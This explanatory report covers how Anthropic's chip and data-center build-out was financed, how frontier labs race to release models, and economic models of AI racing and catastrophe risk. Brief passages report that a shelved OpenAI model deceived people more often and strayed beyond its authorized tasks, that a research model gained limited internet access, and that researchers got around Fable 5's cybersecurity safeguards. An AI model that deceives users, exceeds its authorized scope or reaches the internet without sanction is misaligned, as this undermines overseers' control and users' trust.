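Broadcom's guarantee, or backstop, takes effect if Anthropic defaults. Broadcom can then take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders. If the proceeds do not fully repay them, Broadcom pays the difference, up to a reported $29 billion. The B lenders receive only what remains after the A1 and A2 lenders are repaid in full.

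Suppose Anthropic stopped paying when the vehicle owed the full $34.5 billion, and the racks sold for $15 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders would receive all the sale proceeds, plus the other $15 billion they were owed from Broadcom, and the B lenders would lose their $4.5 billion. If the racks sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would recover $2 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders would lose money only if the racks sold for less than $1 billion or Broadcom failed to pay. This example ignores unpaid interest and the lease payments that would already have reduced the debt.

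The difference between the A2 and B rates limits how much the guarantee can save in interest on the largest class:

(8.5% − 5.75%) × $24 billion = $0.66 billion a year

The real saving is probably smaller. A2 lenders accept a lower rate partly because of Broadcom's promise and partly because they are repaid before the B lenders, and the published rates don't separate the two effects. The saving would also shrink as Anthropic paid off the debt. On the other hand, lenders who wanted 8.5% for $4.5 billion of unprotected debt might have demanded more for $34.5 billion, or refused to lend that much. Even the full $0.66 billion would be less than 2% of Anthropic's annual rate of compute spending by the third quarter. Broadcom's promise probably matters more for the size of the loan than for its interest rate.

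### Loans for the buildings

Lenders also provided about $15.2 billion for five data centers to house these chips, with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. The loans range from $1.3 billion at Abernathy to $5.7 billion at Meridian Arc. At each site, a separate project company borrows the money, builds the data center and leases it to Fluidstack, a cloud company that sublets the space to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

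At the Lake Mariner site, the developer TeraWulf must finish the buildings, and Fluidstack starts paying rent as each one is ready, under a ten-year lease. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay to end it. In return for this promise, Google received the right to acquire TeraWulf shares. Lenders still charge 7.75% on the site's $3.2 billion loan, which Epoch AI attributes to possible construction delays and the limits on Google's promise. The lease on the buildings also runs twice as long as the lease on the chips, so these lenders depend on demand for the space after Anthropic's first chip lease ends.

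Using five projects speeds up construction because each developer already had land, a power connection or permits, and all of them could start without waiting for one company to assemble everything. Borrowing against future rent let the developers start before Anthropic had the money to pay for the buildings itself.

### Suppliers that finance their own customers

Broadcom and Google are guaranteeing payments from customers who use chips that they make or design. This is a form of circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer, lends to it or guarantees its debts, and the customer then buys the supplier's products. Nvidia also finances a customer, CoreWeave, which rents out data centers full of Nvidia chips and needs large amounts of cash up front to buy the chips. Nvidia invested $2 billion in CoreWeave in 2026, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN.

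A supplier's investment can produce orders worth much more than the investment itself. For example, a chipmaker might invest $2 billion in a customer, which reassures banks enough to lend the customer another $6 billion. If the customer spends all $8 billion on chips, the supplier's orders are worth four times its investment. The customer can build a year or more earlier than its own revenue would have allowed. A supplier with a high profit margin can take this risk when an ordinary lender would not.

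The same links would multiply the supplier's losses in a downturn. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose future orders and might owe lenders as much as $29 billion. The Anthropic shares it agreed to buy in November would also lose most or all of their value. The racks would probably sell for less than expected, because whatever ruined Anthropic might also reduce other labs' demand for chips. Lenders value Broadcom's guarantee because Broadcom has other customers and a long record of steady income. But some of that income depends on the same boom, so the guarantee is likely to be weakest in a downturn, when lenders would most need it.

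At least some of the demand is real, even when the financing is circular. Outside investors supplied all of the $30 billion that Broadcom guaranteed, and they expect Anthropic to repay it with revenue from people and companies that use its models. The arrangement fails if those users don't pay enough, since money passing between a supplier and its customer can't repay the outside lenders. Anthropic's revenue is substantial evidence of real demand, but demand may not keep up with the company's commitments.

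Lenders have become more cautious about weaker borrowers. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reported in late November that some of CoreWeave's bonds were trading at about 74 cents on the dollar, which gave buyers a yield of around 18%. Anthropic's chip vehicle pays less than half that rate even on its riskiest debt. The comparison is rough, because CoreWeave's bonds have no collateral and the vehicle's rates were set months earlier, before markets fell in the autumn. Citi and JPMorgan were reportedly trying to pass some of their AI loans on to other investors, and some private lenders had become more selective about data centers.

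### Whether money is the limit

Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth at the leading labs. Its main evidence is the debt behind Anthropic's $50 billion build-out. Lenders committed much of that debt before Anthropic's revenue began rising sharply. Epoch AI also noted that investors bought the $4.5 billion of B debt without any promise from Broadcom.

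Some in the industry describe capital as the bottleneck. TradeInformer quotes Won Kim, who leads AI infrastructure partnerships at Broadcom, as saying that the need for computing power is outpacing what "traditional capital markets can accommodate". Kim's remark is partly a sales pitch, because he was promoting an alternative to those markets. It is also compatible with Epoch AI's conclusion. Ordinary banks and bond investors may have been unable or unwilling to lend Anthropic enough, but Apollo and its partners still found the money and sold about half of the debt to other investors.

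Epoch AI's argument depends on strong companies being willing to guarantee more deals, and they can guarantee only so much. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution* (2026) describes the chip loan as the first transaction on a platform meant to support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. Quartz (2026) reported that the platform would serve OpenAI as well as Anthropic. If every gigawatt required as much debt as the first deal, 20 gigawatts would take about $690 billion, more than twice what the large cloud companies are expected to borrow through bonds in 2026. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share of that debt, its maximum exposure would be about $580 billion. Later deals might need less support once Anthropic has a record of paying on time, and repayments on earlier deals would reduce the total. Even so, Broadcom can't repeat the first deal twenty times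 without taking on much more risk.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, warned that AI financing was growing in a form that is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. The Bank estimated that the large cloud companies, including SpaceX, had just over $4 trillion of debts and commitments. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) notes that the figure covers leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans as well as existing debt. It therefore measures what the companies might have to pay, and most of the money would buy equipment or services they plan to use. The Bank is concerned that the companies made these commitments in expectation of AI revenue, and that lenders can't easily see how many would become a burden at once if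 the revenue fell short.

Epoch AI and the Bank of England examined much the same loans. Epoch AI asked whether labs could raise enough money, and found lenders willing to lend against guarantees and future payments. The Bank examined what would happen to those lenders and guarantors if the payments stopped. Plentiful financing in 2026 speeds up building but also makes a later failure more expensive. The Bank added that AI companies need so much capital that they may be helping to push up interest rates worldwide, which would raise their own future borrowing costs.

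Shareholders had already begun to object to the spending. Meta's shares fell 7% on October 22 after it reported negative free cash flow and raised the lower end of its spending plan. A week later Alphabet lost nearly 13%, about $500 billion of market value, on the worst trading day in its history. Slower growth in its search business contributed to the fall, along with its spending. Microsoft's shares rose after it reported fast cloud growth and positive free cash flow.

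The fall then spread to the wider market. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% on November 5, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Later in the month, companies in the index lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week, then recovered part of it. The Bank of England found that these swings had done little damage to other markets.

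Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, but they had not cut off funding by the end of November. Anthropic completed its record share sale that month, and SpaceX arranged $32 billion of debt to pay for access to chips. CoreWeave's bond prices suggest that weaker companies would have found it much harder to borrow. For the leading labs and the large cloud companies, the autumn's events support Epoch AI's view that money was not yet the main limit, although raising it was becoming more expensive.

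No large cloud company is known to have cut its building plans in response to the sell-off. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan from $175 billion to $170 billion in late October, but that was before the worst of the falls, and it blamed other companies for delivering data center capacity late. It still expected to spend more than $50 billion in the final quarter. TrendForce had earlier given a figure of $190 billion, so Microsoft's cut may have been larger, or that figure may cover a different 12-month period. Tesla, which is building AI data centers but is not a major cloud company, cut its planned capital spending for the year from more than $25 billion to more than $20 billion. Amazon and Alphabet both said they would spend considerably more in 2027.

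Financial analysts have been quicker to change their minds. According to *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026), they trimmed their forecasts for AI spending after the early November falls, while companies that rent out chips said they had customers waiting for years. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft normally update their spending plans in late January or early February, so a decision to build less might not become public before then.

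## The race to release models and features

The large cloud companies build capacity partly for labs that are afraid of falling behind one another. After Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". OpenAI released its own new model, GPT-5.2, 23 days after Google's. Fortune (2025) quoted Altman's rule for dealing with rivals, "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen," and described GPT-5.2 as the first part of a counterattack.

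No lab can build a frontier model from scratch in 23 days, so OpenAI must have been far along in developing GPT-5.2 when Google's model appeared. Within a few weeks, a rival's release can change when a lab ships a model, how long it tests the model first, and what it charges. It can also change how much the lab invests in later models, but that effect takes much longer to appear.

### How quickly customers move

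Most language models accept much the same kind of request, so a company that builds software on one can sometimes switch to another just by changing the model's name in a settings file. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a service called AI Gateway that forwards its customers' requests to whichever model they choose. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports Vercel's finding from November 2026 that models have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. A model that lost half its traffic every six weeks would have about 5% left after six months.

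Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) tracked two model launches in June. Four days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, customers were sending it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to the older Opus 4.8. Daily traffic to GLM 5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released at about a fifth of Opus 4.8's price, grew about 50-fold in two weeks. Little-known companies can attract customers just as fast, at least for a trial. According to Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history*, a model from TypeSafe AI reached more than twice as large a share of teams on its first day as any other recent launch.

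These figures probably overstate how readily most companies switch, because Vercel's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* (2026) found that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was still the most common model in the requests it examined for March 2026. A company that has thoroughly tested its product with one model has good reason to keep using that model.

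Growth in total traffic can also look like customers switching models. Traffic on Vercel's gateway rose by 29% in June. At that rate, it grows by two-thirds in two months. If all the new traffic went to the latest models, they would handle 40% of the total even if no existing customer switched. Some customers must have switched for the share to exceed half, but far fewer than the headline suggests.

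New models also compete on price. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rose from 11% of the tokens that customers used through Vercel's gateway in April to 29% in June and 56% in August, according to *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). They accounted for only 14% of estimated spending in August, so their tokens cost, on average, about an eighth as much as those from closed models.

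A lab with an expensive model therefore has to compete on price as well as quality. *Nobody Wants Anthropic’s Best AI Model Anymore* (Landymore, 2026) reported that spending on Anthropic's flagship model was leveling off. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and cut the price of rereading text the model had already processed by 75%, to 25 cents per million tokens, according to *‘New and Improved’ in AI Models, Anthropic, OpenAI & Google. ARD #154* (Parekh, 2026). This cut matters most to the heaviest users, because agents constantly reread their own work. Anthropic may have been responding to cheaper rivals, or it may have found a less expensive way to run the model.

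### How long a model stays ahead

GPT-4 had no clear rival for most of a year. Then, within four weeks, four companies released models that came close to it or beat it (Willison, 2024, *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* compares that lead with the much shorter ones since, using figures from Epoch AI. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and tracks which model scores highest.

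GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Seventeen models held the top spot between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. Of those seventeen, OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

Epoch AI treats any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one too small to be statistically meaningful. For example, GPT-5.2 scored 153.75 and Gemini 3 Pro 153.43, but their uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. Counting only clear wins would lengthen several leads, though Epoch AI expects the effect to be moderate.

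The count also tracks models rather than companies, so a lab can stay ahead of its rivals for half a year even if its own newer models take the top spot every seven weeks. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, and the two models together kept OpenAI ahead for 194 days in a row. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 replaced its o3-pro and was then replaced by GPT-5 Pro.

Customers also care about more than the overall score. Anthropic's revenue surged in early 2026, even though its best new model of the first quarter, Opus 4.6, scored slightly below an OpenAI model released on the same day. Opus 4.6's strength in coding mattered more to paying companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between the top models is shrinking and that competition is moving toward cost, reliability and usefulness in real work. When scores are this close, a lab can respond to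 a rival without building a better model.

### How often labs release models

Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 67 flagship releases by seven labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot) between March 2023 and mid-July 2026. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days to 8. The series is less regular for the five American labs alone. The table shows both series, along with Segreto's averages for the two leading labs.

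| Period | Seven labs | Five American labs | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 38 days | 37.5 days | – | – |
| 2024 | 29 days | 13.5 days | 116 days | 103 days |
| 2025 | 14 days | 17 days | 55 days | 52 days |
| 2026, to about midyear | 8 days | 11 days | 29 days | 35 days |

In 2025 and 2026, the gaps between releases are longer when only the American labs are counted, as expected with two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, left out. Release dates in Epoch AI's list of models suggest that between February 5 and June 9, 2026, the five American labs together released a main model roughly every 12 days, or about every 10 days with DeepSeek and Moonshot included.

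That explanation doesn't work for the 2024 figures, because removing labs from a list should make the average gap longer, but the five-lab figure is less than half of Segreto's. The two counts must differ in which models they include, or in whether they use an average or a median. Segreto includes only 12 releases for 2024, and a list with more minor updates would have shorter gaps. Releases also tend to come in clusters, which makes the median gap shorter than the average.

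This choice changes the conclusion. In the seven-lab series, the time between releases roughly halves each year after 2024, and Segreto calculates that if this continued, a new frontier model would appear every day by about 2029. In the five-lab series, it fell by less than a fifth between 2024 and mid-2026, and it rose in between. Segreto is also skeptical of the projection, because part of the recent decline came from more labs entering the race and part came from labs no longer saving improvements for an annual flagship, a change they can make only once. His count also omits at least one release. He writes that Meta had released no frontier language model since April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark in April 2026.

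The figures for individual labs are better evidence that something changed inside the companies. Anthropic's average gap fell by 75% between 2024 and 2026, and OpenAI's fell by 66%. But Google's gap widened in 2026, even though it faced the same rivals.

### The first week of September 2026

Four of the largest American developers released models within three days in early September. A CNBC report on "model fatigue", summarized by the Chinese site IT Home, described the week day by day.

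| Day | Company | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, September 1 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| Wednesday, September 2 | Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 |
| Wednesday, September 2 | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Thursday, September 3 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra |

The Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道 reported in *GPT-6、Gemini、Muse密集迭代，大模型王座不再稳固* (2026) that one of the new models overtook another within five hours. OpenAI released Astra over several days, starting with Plus subscribers.

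Altman told CNBC that all the companies were speeding up, partly because everyone had come back from summer vacation. Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at the University of Notre Dame, did not think the timing was a coincidence. He said developers were competing for a share of customers' budgets and wanted to remind them that they were innovating at least as fast as anyone else. The pressure was especially strong on Anthropic and OpenAI, which were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

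Companies can often tell when a rival is about to release something. Noah Faro, the technology lead at the AI finance startup Farsight, told CNBC that companies all rent cloud computing from the same few suppliers, so they can watch how much capacity is available, and that news travels quickly within the industry. A lab with a nearly finished model can then launch it a few days earlier, which would put several releases in the same week without speeding up anyone's research.

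Most of that week's releases were small. Faro described those from Anthropic, Meta and Google as point releases, which improve an existing model, and thought the recent models that had changed the field were Anthropic's Fable 5 in June and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. Suresh Vasudevan, who runs the startup Clockwork Systems, disagreed about the importance of small steps, arguing that each new release is now so strong that people have trouble recognizing a leap.

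Customers must use their own time and compute to find out which new model suits them. Vasudevan said that if his company wanted to evaluate ten models for a task, it might test only five. A lab that releases nothing for several months risks not being among those tested, even if its existing model is still good enough. Zhen Lu, the chief executive of Runpod, which rents out computing power, said that model fatigue was real and that companies felt they had to keep attracting attention.

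### AI features in products people already use

A company that owns a search engine, an office suite, a phone operating system or a social network can add an AI feature for people who already use the product, while a new chatbot has to attract its own users. Google puts AI summaries above its search results, Microsoft has built its Copilot assistant into Word and Excel, and Meta has put an assistant into WhatsApp and Instagram. A company that does this needs enough inference capacity for a large part of its user base from the day it launches the feature.

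Alphabet told investors in July 2025 that more than 2 billion people a month used Google's AI summaries. In May of that year, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta AI had a billion monthly users. Both figures are more than a year old. They count anyone who used the feature even once a month, so they measure reach better than computing demand.

Suppose a search company gives 2 billion people one short AI answer a day, and each answer takes 1,000 tokens to read and write. The feature would use 14 trillion tokens a week. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, another service that passes requests to many models, grew from 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 250 trillion by late November 2026, mainly because of agents. The search feature would use more than twice the earlier amount but less than 6% of the later one. Agents working for far fewer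 customers can therefore create much more demand than short answers for billions of people.

Platform companies can also limit the cost by using small models for simple questions, storing answers to common ones, or introducing a feature country by country. Phone makers can run some models on the phone itself, which uses no data center capacity. These methods matter most for search and social media, where the company usually can't charge separately for the feature and has to pay for it from advertising revenue.

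Companies compete to release AI features for much the same reason they compete to release models. If one search engine answers questions directly and another only lists links, people may switch to the first. A company that earns most of its money from search may therefore offer an AI feature at a loss to protect its profitable search business.

A platform company does not have to build the best model itself. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) notes that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have said they are comfortable letting others lead at the frontier. Both companies own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic and can offer those labs' models to their customers. They still add to the demand for inference but feel less need to answer every release with a model of their own.

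Capacity can fail to keep up with releases. *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (Tauschek and Wong, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on September 3, the day of the Astra release, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the launches overloaded the services.

### Whether rivalry makes AI better sooner

More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress. A lab that used to improve its model by ten points once a year could release ten one-point improvements instead, and its customers would have the same model at the end of the year. Some labs have moved in this direction. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 fourteen weeks after GPT-5, and Epoch AI's index gives the two almost the same score. The Decoder notes that new models now take the top spot more often but by smaller margins.

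Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress has sped up. If every record-setting model is one point on a graph, a period with many releases has more points and therefore more influence on the fitted trend. To address this, Epoch AI also estimated a score for every day by drawing a straight line from each record to the next, a method it calls daily interpolation.

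Suppose the best score rises by 10 points over 100 days. A lab could achieve this by releasing a single model at the end or by releasing ten models, each one point better than the last.

| | One large release | Ten small releases |
|---|---|---|
| Best model available on day 50 | no improvement yet | 5 points better |
| Interpolated score on day 50 | 5 points better | 5 points better |
| Interpolated rate of progress | 0.1 points a day | 0.1 points a day |

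Interpolation gives the same result in both cases, so the number of releases alone can't make progress appear to accelerate. Three of Epoch AI's four measures still showed faster progress, and the conclusion held under all four ways Epoch prepared the data. However, interpolation credits a lab with progress before customers could use the better model, which is appropriate for measuring research but less so for measuring what the public can do with AI.

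The result rules out smaller steps as the full explanation for the acceleration, but it does not show that rivalry was the cause. The change coincided with a technical advance, the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Rivals copied this advance quickly, which probably spread the gains faster than a single company would have. But OpenAI's first reasoning models held the top of the index one after another for more than six months, so OpenAI was hardly responding to a rival that had passed it.

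AI coding tools may also be shortening the time between releases. Anthropic's coding agent already writes most of the company's code, and faster coding could speed up releases even at a lab with no competitors. The gaps between releases have shortened at both Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, which fits this explanation about as well as it fits rivalry. Neither explanation easily accounts for Google's widening gap, since Google has strong coding models as well as strong rivals.

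Some release dates depend on the government. codingwithroby lists five notable models that became available within 16 days in July 2026. Two of them were Fable 5, which returned after the United States lifted export controls on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which had been waiting for a government review. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*, the main question about a new model had lately been whether the administration would let anyone use it. GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 became available on the same Thursday, but OpenAI did not fully control that date.

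The evidence that rivalry matters is therefore strongest for timing and prices. OpenAI's code red is direct evidence that a rival's model changed a lab's plans within weeks. Rivalry probably also speeds up underlying progress, because labs that fear losing customers raise more money and buy more compute. Release dates can't show how large that effect is.

### Testing under deadline pressure

A lab in a hurry can save time by testing its model less before release. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet its launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams.

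In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangerous abilities, compared with several months for GPT-4. Some testers had less than a week with o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automation can save a lot of time on known risks, but it is less likely to help with problems like those that took two months to find.

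OpenAI also changed its safety policy that month. The new version lets the company adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must disclose the change publicly and keep its own protections at a higher level.

Problems can also emerge soon after a release that shows no evidence of being rushed. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards within days of its launch on June 9, 2026. The government imposed export controls on the model on June 12, and Anthropic withdrew it until July 1. Anthropic's tests had missed an important weakness, but longer tests might have missed it too.

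Later that summer, despite the competition, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, Axios reported on August 18. Siegler wrote the next day that the labs might have become more cautious in order to shut out smaller competitors, cut their spending before selling shares, or cope with a shortage of compute. He also thought they might be genuinely worried by what their newest models could do.

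Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models that it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI put tighter controls on the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic and Google also limited access to the cybersecurity versions of their models that week. All three companies kept releasing models quickly but withheld some of the most dangerous abilities from the general public.

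OpenAI stopped again on September 20, after a research model gained limited internet access. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and now runs its frontier training without live internet access. A pause in training hurts a lab more than a delayed launch does, because expensive chips may sit idle and every later model may be delayed too. Still, 11 days is less than a quarter of the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays on top.

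Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more often and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

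These were also commercial problems, since few companies want an agent that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions. But OpenAI had strong reasons to release something, because it was preparing to sell shares and Anthropic had just overtaken it in revenue. It still accepted the delay and launched a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are now slowing its releases.

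## Why rivals go faster than they would choose together

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, soon voiced support. Their companies still competed for the same customers and investors, and each had to consider that if it slowed down, a rival might press ahead. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, starting with races for patents.

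### From patents to AI

A patent gives the whole prize to whoever invents first. Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz's *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980) model firms that can spend more on research to make an early discovery more likely. Each firm considers its own gain from a better chance of winning but ignores its rivals' loss, so the firms spend more on speed than they would if they decided together.

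Suppose two firms are competing for a patent worth $100 million. At normal speed each has an even chance of winning, worth $50 million. Either can spend $20 million to hurry, which raises its chance to 80% if the other does not, for an expected gain of $60 million after the expense. If both hurry, their chances are even and each expects only $30 million, but that is still more than the $20 million a firm would expect if it stayed slow while its rival hurried. Both therefore hurry, and each ends up $20 million worse off than if they had agreed not to. Customers may still gain from getting the invention sooner, so the faster pace isn't necessarily worse for society as a whole.

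Having more rivals can make each firm hurry more or less, depending on how it pays for research. In Loury's model, firms commit their research budgets at the start, and each firm spends less when it has more rivals. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde got the opposite result in 1980 by letting firms pay as they went.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, 1983) examines races between firms that watch each other's progress. A firm that falls behind may give up, which lets the leader slow down. The race stays intense if the follower can still overtake the leader, as Anthropic did when it passed OpenAI in revenue.

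*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer safety precautions, but the fewer the winner has taken, the more likely a disaster becomes. The disaster would harm everyone, whereas the loser of a patent race loses only the prize. More teams, and more enmity between them, can increase the danger, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. The danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to skip precautions.

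### The pace of a single lab

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies such a race between three labs. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The results therefore describe a possible future race, not how much rivalry speeds up AI today.

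Each lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, fairly close to OpenAI's even split between R&D and inference in 2025. A lab's capability grows at this pace:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

- F is the lab's capability, which runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end.
- t is time in months, so dF/dt is the capability gained per month.
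- K is the lab's total compute, and x is the share of it that goes to capability research.
- φ(F), phi, is the productivity of research at capability F. It rises tenfold over the period because better models help with the research.
- ε, epsilon, determines how much extra compute speeds up research. Gan sets it at one half, so four times the research compute doubles the pace.

Compute doubles every six months in the model. That is a fourfold increase each year, about what OpenAI achieved in 2025.

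If a lab keeps x constant, solving the equation gives T, the number of months the takeoff period lasts:

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50% ÷ x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

The 18 is the length in months at full speed. The 12 is the number of months research capacity takes to double, twice as long as compute takes. For a lab that halves its research share to 25%, the square root is 1.414 and the last bracket is 1.828, so the right side is 3.586. That equals 2 to the power of 1.842, so T is 12 × 1.842, or 22.1 months.

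Halving the research share thus adds only about four months to an 18-month period. Without growth in compute, the same cut would stretch the period to 25.5 months, which is still much less than double because research has diminishing returns. Growth in compute removes 3.4 of those 7.5 extra months, because a slower lab does more of its work later, when it has more chips.

A lab can even stop development for a year and then resume at the original full speed with far less of its compute. Gan calculates in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), that one eighth of the lab's compute would then do the work that took half at the start. The lab could use the rest for safety research or customers.

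### What a lab gains and risks by hurrying

The lab that wins the contest for commercial leadership receives a prize. An early arrival improves a lab's chance of winning, p, but doesn't guarantee it:

p = e^(−κT) ÷ (the sum of e^(−κT) over all the labs)

Here e is the constant, about 2.718, and κ (kappa) measures how much an early arrival helps. Gan sets κ at 0.075 per month, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with one third when all three are level.

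This gain has to be weighed against the risk of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. Either one at any lab would wipe out the value of all the labs. Some of the risk comes from having a powerful model in use and builds up month by month. The rest comes from training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it at the 5% share cuts the risk at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. A slower lab is better prepared when it reaches each level, but it also spends longer there.

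Gan combines the prize and the risk in each lab's payoff:

payoff = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Π × p + B)

- H is the total danger that the labs create over the period, and e^(−H) is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe.
- r is the rate at which a lab discounts later income, 0.25% a month.
- Π, capital pi, is the value of the prize.
- B is what each surviving lab is worth without the prize. Gan makes Π three times as large as B.

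When one lab speeds up, it endangers all three but counts only the danger to itself. It keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier and of its better odds. If the labs decided together, the prize would give them no reason to hurry, because one of them would win it at any speed. They would accept another month of delay whenever it reduced H by at least r, or 0.0025. A competing lab demands a much larger reduction:

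N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

N is the number of labs, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, which is one half here. A competing lab therefore waits a month only if the delay adds 33 times as much safety as the labs would require if they decided together.

### How much of the gap the contest explains

Racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months. It would take 69 months under a rule that set the same research share for every lab to maximize their joint payoff. The table also shows the result when Gan removes only one of the two causes of racing. The 37 months in the second row come from applying the formula for T to Gan's research share.

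| Version of the race | Research share | Length | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs compete for the prize and each counts only the danger to itself | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs compete, but each counts all the danger its own research creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect the prize, but each lab counts only the danger to itself | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
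| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. Removing the contest first lowers it to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction. If the labs first start counting all the danger they create, the probability drops to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the reduction. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65%.

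The order in which the two causes are removed matters because they multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger acts as if every gain from speed were three times as large, including the gain from better odds of winning. Removing either cause also removes this amplification, so the one removed first appears to account for most of the slowdown.

The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan refits the model to a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, the contest explains 44% of the gap on average, less than labs' disregard for the danger to others. The contest's share is 69% if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second.

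A research share of 0.06% is nearly a halt. A takeoff period of 69 months is best only for the labs, because the calculation leaves out customers' gains from earlier AI and the public's losses in a catastrophe. Gan also considers a rule that can delay AI's arrival by at most a year. Under that rule, the best research share is 7.7%, the takeoff period lasts 30 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 47%.

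### More labs, open publication and one lab slowing alone

Adding labs speeds up the race in the main version of Gan's model. With two labs, they put 11% of their compute into capability research and the race takes 27.7 months. With four, they put in 95%, which is everything left after safety research, and it takes 14.6 months. This version assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, competing labs may do less research as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

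If every lab published its capability findings immediately, each lab's research would move the whole industry forward and give no lab a lead over its rivals. Each lab would also weigh the full danger of its own research, so the labs would slow to the same pace as under a common rule.

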